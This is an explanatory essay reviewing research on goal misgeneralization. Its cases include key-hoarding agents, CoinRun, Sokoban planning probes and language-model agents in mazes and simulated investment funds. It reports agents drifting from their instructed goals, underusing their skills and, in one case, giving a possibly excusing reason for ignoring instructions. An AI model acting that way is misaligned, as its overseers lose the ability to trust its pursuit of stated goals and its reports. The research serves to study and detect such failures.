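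The researchers trained agents on 50 mazes and tested them on new ones with varying amounts of lava, repeating each experiment 20 times. With the evaluator, Skipper pursued impossible targets significantly less often and did better on the new mazes. A second planner, LEAP, also improved. LEAP plans a single sequence of subgoals, so one impossible subgoal can ruin the whole plan. In the sword-and-shield game, it failed so often on the standard 12 by 12 mazes that the researchers used 8 by 8 mazes instead.

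Rejecting bad targets may not explain all of the gain. On the smaller mazes, LEAP did best with a training mix that also gave the most accurate distances to targets the agent could reach. The extra training examples therefore seem to have improved the agent's planning in general.

Zhao considers the distinction between goal and capability misgeneralization sensible as a description of behaviour, but doesn't build on it in the thesis. Zhao counts rejecting impossible targets as a way to reduce goal misgeneralization, which is reasonable if "goal" means the agent's current target.

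But the top-level reward in these experiments is for defeating the monster, and nothing suggests that the agents had learned to pursue anything else. They chose an impossible means to that end, and correcting their estimates of what they could reach was enough to improve their choices. If "goal" means the terminal goal, the evaluator corrected a planning error.

The evaluator would do little for an agent that hoards keys. A surplus key is a real object that the agent can easily reach, so an accurate evaluator would accept it as a target. To stop hoarding, the agent needs a better estimate of the key's value once it has the key. The evaluator improves that estimate only when the error comes from misjudging whether, or how soon, the agent can reach something.

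The experiments also used simple networks and small, controlled mazes. Zhao acknowledges that results on a broader benchmark such as Procgen, the source of the game behind keys and chests, would be more convincing. The methods assume that the basic rules stay the same on new maps, which is true of keys and chests because only the numbers of keys and chests change.

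## Inside trained networks: CoinRun and Sokoban

Few trained agents have a separate manager whose subgoals an experimenter can read. The key collector is a single network that turns a picture into a move, so any subgoal it has must lie in its activations, the numbers it computes in between. Researchers who looked inside other game-playing networks found two parts that favour different things in a CoinRun agent, and plans reaching dozens of moves ahead in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

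### The coin, the wall and the way right

In the platform game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the far right end during training, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the map. The agent's actor and critic share one image-processing network, and each has its own smaller network on top.

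The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the maps, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the map than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so the critic had apparently learned to expect reward at the wall.

When the end wall was then made passable, the critic's estimate was highest while the agent was touching the wall, before going through. An actor that also favoured this position would stop there or come back after passing through. This actor kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall.

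The coin, the wall and the direction form a small goal hierarchy. Reaching the wall was a way to get the coin, and moving right was a way to reach the wall. The designers rewarded getting the coin, but the critic responds to reaching the wall, and the actor responds to moving right. "It wants to reach the wall" and "it wants to move right" therefore each describe one part of the agent, and no single goal describes the whole agent.

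The more useful description depends on whether training continues. With the policy frozen, only the actor affects behaviour, so "moves right" predicts it better. If training continued with the passable wall, the critic would affect behaviour again. Suppose its estimate is 9 at the wall and 6 beyond it. The step through the wall then scores 0.999 × 6 − 9, or about −3, so training would at first make that step less likely. The agent might begin stopping at the wall, and an observer would conclude that its goal had changed, although the critic had given the wall a higher value all along.

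The wall test's result, 114 out of 114, is weaker evidence about the actor than it looks. Every successful training episode ended at the coin, so the actor never had to learn to stop anywhere, and an actor that was heading for the wall might also have kept running. The agent also isn't completely indifferent to the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often than that, even with no randomly placed coins in training.

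The same comparison would be easy to make for the key collector. An experimenter could take pictures in which the agent already holds enough keys, add or remove a key or a chest, and see how the critic's estimate and the actor's next move change. If a surplus key changed the actor's move but not the critic's estimate, the fault would lie in the actor, or in the information it uses from the shared network.

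### Reading a plan with a probe

The CoinRun tests change what the agent sees and record its outputs. Studies of Sokoban also examine the network's internal computations. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network with three layers that run three times before each move. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in transition model. Unlike the key collector, it carries memory from one step to the next. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

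The researchers read these numbers with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to predict a fact from a network's activations, without changing the network. One of their probes predicts, for each square, in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. For each answer k, the probe computes

score(k) = w_k · g

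where g is the list of 32 activations for that square and w_k is a list of 32 weights. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. With only 160 weights in total, the probe could hardly solve the puzzle by itself. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw observation of the board, and these did far worse. The network must therefore have worked out much of the answer.

Across the whole board, the predicted pushes form routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, a longer route replaced an initial short one because the short one was blocked. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained similar probes on difficult puzzles and could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

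### Is the plan in use?

A network may compute something without using it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found an example in robots that follow written instructions. They left the scene unchanged but altered the instruction to name a different object within reach. In simulation, the four control systems they tested still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in at most 13.0%. Yet linear probes could accurately recover the new object's identity from the activations.

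To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers edit the activations and see whether behaviour changes to match. This is called an intervention. Bush and colleagues add the probe's own weights to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

For example, suppose a square has only two activations, g = (1, 1), and the probe's weights are (2, 0) for "right" and (0, 3) for "never". The scores are 2 and 3, so the probe predicts "never". Adding the weights for "right" to the activations changes them to (3, 1) and the scores to 6 and 3, so the probe now predicts "right". If the agent then pushes the box right, the network was probably using those activations to decide.

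The researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one for either the agent or a box. The agent normally chooses the short route. They added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the puzzle using the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
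|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success of the random edits varied greatly from one set of weights to another, so the evidence for box routes in the first layer is fairly weak, though it is strong in the third layer. After successful edits, the probes also showed the new route in the activations, which suggests the agent had changed its plan and wasn't just avoiding the edited squares.

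These were 200 puzzles of each type, all made by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024 on about 24,000 situations from difficult standard puzzles. Their edit changes the activations h only as much as it needs to raise the score of a probe with weights p to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

They also set the scores of the competing directions to zero. The table compares how well each probe predicted the agent's behaviour with how often an edit changed that behaviour as intended. Predictive accuracy is an F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and would be 100 for a perfect probe. The best-case column counts an edit as successful if at least one alternative direction worked without causing an obvious dead end.

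| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The planned box moves clearly influence what the agent does. The probes predict the next box and the next target, the closest things here to a subgoal, moderately well, but editing their representations has little effect. From the F1 scores alone, an experimenter might have concluded that the network picks a box and then works out how to move it.

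The failed edits also don't prove that the network doesn't use this information. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the network stores its planned moves in particular channels (each with one number per square), which can be read directly without a probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on the probe. The probe had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, so part of each probe-based edit changed the wrong channels.

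They also erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

### Time to think before the first move

An experimenter can also give a network with memory extra time to think by showing it the same picture several times and ignoring the moves it chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that six such steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Their 2025 paper reports the same 4.7% gain for ten repetitions. Harder puzzles benefited more. When Bush and colleagues gave their network five extra steps, the plans their probes read from it became steadily more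 accurate.

The most informative puzzles are those that the network solved with six extra steps but not without them. Without the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the others. Because the same weights solved these puzzles with more time, the failures point to a planning error. An observer who saw only the failures might suspect that training had made "get a box onto a target" the agent's terminal goal, since a box on a target earns 1 point immediately, while finishing the puzzle earns 10. Comparing the network's performance with and without extra time gives stronger evidence of which level of the hierarchy contains the error than watching its moves could.

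The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, apparently to gain time to plan, although every step loses 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops, most of which began in the first five steps of a puzzle. The plan was worse at the start of a loop than at comparable moments elsewhere (an F1 score of 51 against 68), and it then improved about 60% faster per step. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a puzzle removed about three quarters of the early loops. In at least 60% of puzzles, when the researchers made the agent wait instead of walking a loop, it took the same path as it had after the loop for at least the next 30 steps.

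The key collector's detours can't have this purpose, because a network without memory gains nothing from extra time. To run the thinking-time test on keys and chests, someone would first have to train a network with memory and check that it hoards keys too. If it then hoarded less after a few extra steps, that would be evidence for a planning error. If it hoarded just as much, it could have the wrong goal or be following a fixed rule that more computation doesn't change.

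### A plan that loses

The Sokoban network can represent a plan that it doesn't carry out. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues built a puzzle in which a box could reach its target by two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared in the activations at first. The channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the route with slightly stronger activation soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between those channels, both routes stayed active.

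It is less clear what makes one route stronger. The 2024 study looked for a representation of how good each plan was but didn't find one. It concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't choose between plans by comparing their values. The 2025 paper argues that a route's strength acts as a learned value, raised by high activations at targets and lowered by obstacles. This value doesn't depend on the route's length, although the training reward penalizes every step. The agent usually takes short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

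On this basis, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, the kind of system that Barnett designed keys and chests to reveal. The label is reasonable for a network that builds and selects plans internally. But Sokoban has no equivalent of the surplus key, because the designers want the boxes on targets in every puzzle, both in training and afterwards. So although the interventions show that the plans guide the agent's moves, they don't show how to recognize a network that plans skilfully for the wrong goal.

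### Looking for a goal instead of a plan

The closest study of a goal inside such an agent uses another network that Langosco and colleagues trained. A mouse learned to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) that three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for path length. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

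About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. But moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must also track it in other ways.

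These channels represent where the cheese is, and the edits show that the mouse often goes where they indicate. That is good evidence that cheese is one of the things the agent steers towards, but it doesn't show whether the agent pursues cheese for its own sake. The question hardly arises in this maze, since the cheese isn't a means to anything else. The method would at least help explain why the key collector chases the icons in its inventory display. If the icons activate the same channels as real keys, and erasing that activity stops the chase, the agent is mistaking the icons for keys.

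No 2026 study appears to have gone further and located a terminal goal inside an agent of this kind. Brown and Young infer their maze agents' goals from training history and behaviour, not from activations. Related work has found subgoals in networks that predict sequences. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that probes of a network trained to predict gridworld agents' behaviour could identify an agent's current subgoal, with accuracy rising from 30% in the early layers to about 50% in the later ones. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) transplanted subgoals between tasks, but in a language model that writes code.

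### What to look for in the key collector

A similar study of the key collector could start with probes for the agent's future moves. The experimenter would train them on the original maps, where the agent regularly opens chests, and apply them to the test maps when it turns towards a surplus key. The experimenter would then suppress any route to that key, as Bush and colleagues suppressed the short route. The table shows what each of the four readings of the agent predicts.

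| Reading | Routes in the activations | After suppressing the route to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Keys are the goal | A route to the key and none to a chest | Turns to another key or wanders |
| Chests are the goal, with a bad plan | A route through the key and on to a chest | Goes to the chest |
| Both are valued | Separate routes to the key and a chest, with the key's stronger | Goes to the chest |
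| No goal, only learned responses | No route, only the next move | Responds to whatever else is in view |

Finding separate routes would mean that a chest plan is present but outweighed, like the losing route in Sokoban. The agent's only goal could still be chests, and it could be overestimating how much a surplus key will help.

If the probe found no route to a chest, the result would be harder to interpret. Without memory, the key collector may plan only a few steps ahead, too few to include a distant chest. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without memory, so the key collector could still have a plan. The probe could also fail on the new maps, so the experimenter would need to check that it finds a route to a chest on those maps when the agent is about to open one.

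Finding where a route to a key begins would be more revealing. In Sokoban, routes begin at the boxes and the targets. If the key collector works similarly, its routes to keys may begin at chests and run backwards through the keys it needs. The experimenter could erase the chests from the activations and leave the keys, much as Mini and colleagues moved the cheese. If the route to a key then vanished, this would show that the network represents the key as a means to a chest. If the route remained, the key would have the same role in the network as a target has in Sokoban. That would be better evidence for a key goal than any number of detours.

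Even then, the network might have learned in training that fetching keys always leads to reward, and have stopped checking for chests. The experimenter could therefore also use a probe to test whether the network represents that the agent has more keys than there are chests left. If it does, but editing this information doesn't change the hoarding, the agent resembles the robots that encoded an instruction without following it. If the network wrongly represents a shortage of keys, and correcting that stops the hoarding, the agent was planning from a false belief.

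## Language-model agents: useless keys and leftover subgoals

Unlike the key collector, which was never told to open chests, a language-model agent gets its goal in writing. Its prompt can state which steps are only means and when to stop pursuing them, and an experimenter can ask the agent what it is trying to do. This makes an error easier to recognise, but the error could still mean either that the agent has dropped the stated goal or that it is pursuing that goal badly.

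### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes the closest match to keys and chests. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights. It sees a maze as a grid of symbols and chooses one step at a time, with instructions to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The agent picks up a key by stepping onto it, and can then open a door by walking up to it.

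The researchers used three kinds of maze, with about 100 runs on each. In the first, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The second had a key but no door. The third had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, and for comparison the agent also ran through copies of these mazes without the key.

| Maze | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Took the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
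| Key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two equal routes, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two equal routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

The agent can clearly use a key as a means to an end. When there was no door, it left the key alone in 83% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with a goal of collecting keys. It still took the key in the other 17%, and that needs explaining.

Some of those pickups may not be errors. Picking up a key on a shortest route adds no steps, so an agent with the right goal and a perfect plan could still do it. The researchers don't report how many pickups involved a detour. In the mazes with two equal routes, none did, so choosing the route with the key isn't an error under either reading. At most, it shows that the agent prefers the key when the routes are otherwise equal.

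The paper also reports that 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves in the doorless mazes went towards the key. This doesn't establish a strong attraction. Only about 3% of all moves were non-optimal, so the non-optimal moves towards the key make up about 2% of the total. The paper also doesn't report what percentage random errors would produce, which could be almost anything depending on the positions of the key and the goal. If the goal is up and to the right of the agent on an open grid and the key is down and to the left, both wrong directions lead towards the key, so an agent that errs at random would score 100%. If the key is up and to the right as well, the same agent would score 0%.

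An agent choosing at random between the two equal routes would take each about 50% of the time, and 67.3% of about 100 independent runs would be well above that. But the agent may have other preferences, such as going right before going down. The copies without a key could have shown how often it takes the same route anyway, but the researchers compare the two sets of runs by success, accuracy and path overlap, not by choice of route. The key did little harm, as success was four percentage points lower with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

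### Games or the prompt?

The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that it doesn't always suppress this association in favour of the goal in the prompt. This is plausible, and would mean that the agent slightly values keys whether or not they help.

The prompt may be a simpler explanation. The paper gives only one prompt for all three kinds of maze. That prompt explains that keys unlock doors, with an example maze that has both. Its only instruction marked "important" is to pick up the key before trying to open the door. At every step, the agent also sees a status line showing whether it has a key. In a maze without a door, the agent could take that line as a sign of an unfinished task. But the prompt does say to fetch the key only if a door blocks the path, so an agent that overlooks this condition is making a planning error,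 much like Gopher when it asked for the value of a number.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing the prompt's wording. If the prompt described a "tile" that opens a "gate", the rules would stay the same but most of the association with games would disappear. If the agent still went for useless tiles, the prompt's emphasis would be the likelier cause. The reverse test would keep a square marked "key" and delete everything about what keys do. The experimenter could also place the key at various distances from the shortest route, as in the surplus-key test for the key collector. Because this agent has been asked to save steps, every detour works against its stated goal.

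### A blurred map of the maze

The researchers also trained probes on the model's activations, though only in mazes without keys. A small nonlinear probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It did best in mazes of one size, where it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two squares off. The model therefore seems to have a rough map of the maze that is imprecise about the most important squares, those of the agent and the goal.

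An agent with a blurred map can make a wrong move while heading for the right goal. To see how often this happens, the researchers worked out the best route on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map, so false beliefs about the maze could explain many of the errors without a second goal. This evidence is limited because the agent's moves fit the real maze (about 87% optimal) better than they fit the decoded maps (82.5%), so some of the blur must come from the probe.

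The maps were also hard to edit. The researchers took activations from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else and copied them into a single layer. In 456 attempts, this never changed the agent's move. Copying them into every layer at once did change it, so the information is probably spread across layers.

A useful experiment would be to apply such a probe to the mazes with a useless key. If the probe marked the key's square as "goal", the model might be treating the key as an end. The experimenter would also need to test other unfamiliar objects, since the probe might mark anything new as "goal".

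### Skills that an agent doesn't use

A language-model agent may fail because it lacks a skill or because it doesn't use one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by testing each skill on its own. They then predict how well the agent would do on a larger task if it used those skills fully, and compare the prediction with what it actually does:

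GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

E[R] is the agent's average score on the larger task, E[R₀] is the average score from random choices, and E[R*] is the score predicted if the agent fully used its skills. A result of 1 means the agent fully uses its skills, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The tasks involve stacking three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one, the agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. The researchers first record how accurately the agent estimates the height of a single block when that is its only task. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated agent's towers average 16.8 cm and the real agent's average 16.2 cm, then GD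 is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

In the other tasks, the agent divides the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. It may only have to name an arrangement, or it may have to build one while some of its actions fail and Wikipedia passages interrupt it. The hardest version combines all this with measuring.

Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, then went ahead without them and built poor towers.

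This is the opposite of hoarding, because the agents neglect a means that would help them. Everitt and colleagues describe it as a lack of motivation, but they acknowledge two other explanations. The agents may not see how the smaller skills combine, which would be a planning error. They nearly always had the right approach, though for some tasks they needed a nudge to consider more than one arrangement. Training may also have given them other aims, such as keeping answers short and finishing promptly, which they would then be trading off against the stated goal.

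Even a weak preference for brevity would be enough to outweigh the benefit of another reading, because one more reading adds very little height. Suppose the agent must choose between blocks of 7.5 and 8 cm. With one reading of each, it picks the shorter block about 32% of the time, and with ten readings of each, about 7% of the time. The extra 18 readings add only about an eighth of a centimetre to the tower on average. An error that loses so little height is weak evidence about the agent's goal.

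Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its skills allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse. Offering a single command that takes ten readings at once might be more informative. An agent that was saving steps should use the command, while one that saw no point in repeated readings would have no particular reason to.

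### An easier subgoal in the way

Testing one skill at a time can also show that an agent identifies the right step but doesn't take it. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that choose from a list of actions without writing out any reasoning. Two are built on GPT-6 Luna and three on Qwen3.8-27B. In a simulated household, the models did much worse on tasks whose steps had a fixed order, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table. One model, JEV, completed 70.8% of tasks in which it could place two objects in either order, but only 14.7% of fixed-order tasks.

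The researchers collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the table holding, for example, an unheated mug. JEV assigned a probability of 63.8% to putting the object down and 14.6% to steps towards heating, cleaning or cooling it. When the researchers removed the table from the instructions and left only "heat a mug", the probability of heating, cleaning or cooling steps rose to 77.6%. All six models shifted in the same direction.

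JEV could therefore get the mug heated, but the nearby table diverted it. A planning error is at least as likely as a goal of getting mugs onto tables, which the failures alone might suggest. Putting the mug down completes half of the task in one move, while heating it takes several moves and brings it no closer to the table. Advice to consider dependencies between the requirements hardly helped, changing success by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points. A worked example of the right order raised one model's success rate from 41.7% to 58.3%, but the strongest model's fell from 89.7% to 85.3%. Where the example helped, the fault was probably in the plan, since the instructions already contained both parts of the goal.

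### A temporary subgoal that outlasts its purpose

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents give up a subgoal once it has served its purpose. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with the stated goal of minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it held. But first it had to maximize profit until the fund reached $5 billion. Then it had to immediately start buying stocks based only on low emissions and sell its high-emission stocks.

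The agent had to look up the fund's size. The researchers secretly set the fund to reach $5 billion after between 2 and 64 quarters of trading, then watched the agent for ten more quarters. Profit corresponds to the keys, and reaching $5 billion corresponds to having enough of them. Unlike the key collector, this agent is given the condition in writing.

They measured "goal drift" in two ways. The score for drift through action compares the tested agent's purchases with those of an agent that never had the temporary subgoal. If the comparison agent puts 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks and the tested agent puts in 60%, the score is 0.2. The score for drift through inaction measures how much of the final portfolio is still in the old profitable stocks, relative to the comparison agent.

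Drift grew with the length of the profit phase, but the four models differed greatly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction, after 64 quarters and about 90,000 tokens. For each model, the researchers generated a single profit phase and started all 20 test runs from it, so an odd decision in that phase could have affected every run.

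The agents consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. After the switch, for instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks but failed to sell many of the old ones. A lasting goal of profit is a poor explanation for this, because an agent with that goal would also keep buying profitable stocks. Claude 3.5 Haiku looks more like an agent that has returned to its main goal but carried out only half of the plan. GPT-4o mini's behaviour fits a leftover goal better, though it could also have missed the switch or continued out of habit.

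To look for causes of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift rose as these strings accumulated, which suggests that the agents tend to continue whatever pattern their earlier replies set. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

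A leftover subgoal need not be stored anywhere in the model. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that their coding model kept looking up its next subgoal in the task description while it worked. It did this through certain attention heads, the parts that fetch information from earlier text. When the researchers made these heads read a different task description, the model switched to that task's next step about 94% of the time. When they transplanted the heads' record of which steps were complete, the model chose the step that this record implied about 57% of the time, compared with 3% when they used random heads. If the investment agents work similarly, one with the right goal could misjudge its progress, select the profit phase again from its instructions and keep buying oil stocks.

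Outside pressure makes drift harder to interpret. In some runs, the agents also received news articles and emails urging them towards profit, and drift increased. Messages that appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for instance towards pension funds, worked better than blunt demands. An agent that gives in to these appeals may be pursuing a more general goal from its training, to help people, rather than the leftover subgoal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) similarly identifies fit with the model's values as one likely factor in drift, along with pressure and accumulated context, in coding agents that must keep to a written constraint. The runs without pressure are therefore the better test of whether a subgoal persists.

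### Newer models in the same game

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the goals reversed, using models current in late 2025. The agent first had to cut emissions below a threshold and then maximize profit. The newer models consistently recognized when the first phase had ended, and all but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted little afterwards.

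Models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already carried on for ten quarters past the switch. After a 32-quarter first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right portfolio within ten quarters. Most of the others named the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Haiku also switched only partway, but with the opposite subgoal, so a preference for profit can't explain both results.

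Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. In a related test without a temporary subgoal, GPT-5 mini took over a drifted portfolio and didn't fully correct it. Once the prompt stated that its budget included money already invested, it reliably made the full correction. Since one clarifying sentence changed its behaviour, the model probably had the right goal but had misunderstood what it was allowed to sell.

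In another test, the researchers rewrote the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters without announcing the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the new goal with extended reasoning but kept pursuing the old one without it. Reasoning helped less with leftover subgoals, where the model drifted with or without it. Recovery also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

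### Asking the agent

Arike and colleagues also asked each agent at the end of a run to state the goal it was generally following. The answers mostly matched the agents' behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named the right goal, while GPT-4o mini often named a wrong one. In runs without outside pressure, agents that answered wrongly almost always described a mixture of profit and low emissions, as an agent that values both might. One exception to the match came after long profit phases without pressure, when Haiku drifted less than GPT-4o but stated a drifted goal more often.

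An agent's correct statement of its goal is weak evidence that it has kept that goal, because it can copy the statement from the prompt. Suppose an agent that has kept its goal states it correctly 98% of the time, and one that has drifted does so 70% of the time. A correct statement then favours a kept goal by only 1.4 to 1, while a wrong one favours drift by 15 to 1, so it makes sense to give a wrong statement more weight.

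Reports of effort are similarly limited. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to rate their motivation for a task from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable and predicted which of two tasks a model would choose. But their correlation with the quality of the work, as judged by a language model, was only 0.33 for ratings given before the task and 0.41 for those given afterwards. Even these correlations may partly reflect difficulty, since a model could give a low rating to a task it can't do well, such as counting to a billion.

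The reasoning an agent writes before it acts can be more useful, because it may show where the plan goes wrong. In one run by Menon and colleagues, Qwen3-235B correctly stated that profit was now its only objective and called two low-emission stocks "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them, saying it had no explicit orders to sell. If this was its real reason, it had misunderstood its instructions. But the prompt already told it to move old investments into better stocks, so the stated reason may have been an excuse for continuing as before. An experimenter could check by adding to the prompt that no sale needs approval. If the agent still didn't sell, its explanation would be much less credible.

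An explanation given after the event is even less reliable. Liu and colleagues' models gave more credit to the first step towards heating or cleaning the object when they saw a complete successful run than when they saw only the run up to that point. JEV's average score for such steps rose from 0.41 to 0.59. A model that can explain afterwards why a step mattered may not have recognized this when it had to act.

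Sen Sharma and colleagues offer a method that doesn't rely on the agent's own account. They copied the output of the attention heads into a separate run of the same model and asked it to describe the operation. Descriptions taken three tokens before the model began to write the code for a step matched that code more than 90% of the time. Accuracy averaged only 36% on tasks where the model had to infer a rule from examples.

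A similar readout from an investment agent might show that it was about to buy an oil stock for profit, but not necessarily why it wanted profit. An agent that has adopted profit as its terminal goal would take the same next step as one that wrongly believes the fund is still below $5 billion. Repeating the fund's size just before the purchase would help distinguish them, because only the agent with the false belief should then change what it buys.

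## Would a better planner stop collecting keys?

Better planning might stop an agent from hoarding keys, since a good planner should work out that a surplus key opens nothing. But Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, just after giving keys and chests as an example, that better planning can also make an agent with the wrong goal worse. An engineer who can't tell what the key collector wants may therefore not be able to rely on better planning to end the hoarding.

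### Better predictions, biased reward

The argument concerns agents that plan with two learned models. The transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next situation s from the last situation and the action a taken there. The reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts the reward r in that situation. PlaNet is one such agent. At each step it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the rewards it expects along the way.

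If such an agent keeps choosing routes that turn out to be blocked, a better transition model should help. But if its reward model is biased towards keys, the same improvement could make it hoard more of them, because it would get better at planning how to collect them.

The size of the bias matters a good deal here. Suppose the reward model correctly gives 1 for each chest but also gives b for each key. A planner that makes no other mistakes will accept a loss of chest reward only if the extra keys make up for it, so

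chest reward lost ≤ b · (keys it collects − keys the best plan collects)

if we ignore the discounting of the keys. On a map with ten keys and three chests, there are at most seven extra keys. With b at 0.05, the planner can lose no more than about 0.35 of a possible return of nearly 3.

Better planning can therefore increase the true reward even if the agent still hoards keys. In the earlier example, an agent that takes all ten keys before opening the three chests earns a return of 2.83 out of a possible 2.94, because it needs only 5 steps to reach each object. A worse planner that needed 10 steps per object would open only two chests before the episode ended and earn 1.78.

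The outcome is worse if the reward model gives no reward for opening chests. An inefficient key collector may open some chests by accident, while an efficient one opens only those on its shortest route through the keys. Better planning could then reduce the true reward, a risk noted in the paper.

But keys and chests is an odd example for this argument, because a separately trained reward model would probably learn that picking up keys earns no reward. On the training maps, the agent was never rewarded for picking up a key and was always rewarded for stepping onto a chest with one. These events happen at different steps, so a model trained to predict the reward at each step has plenty of evidence to tell them apart. CoinRun is a better example, because a reward model could easily have attributed the reward to reaching the wall beside the coin.

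A learned estimate of future return is more likely to be wrong, because a key was worth almost as much as a chest on the training maps. An agent that applied that value to a map with many keys would overrate each surplus key by nearly 1.

### A search that stops too soon

Planners often depend on such estimates because they can't search to the end of the task. They look n steps ahead and add a learned value for the situation they expect to reach. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) notes that a perfectly accurate value fully makes up for the steps left unsearched, provided the planner makes no other approximations.

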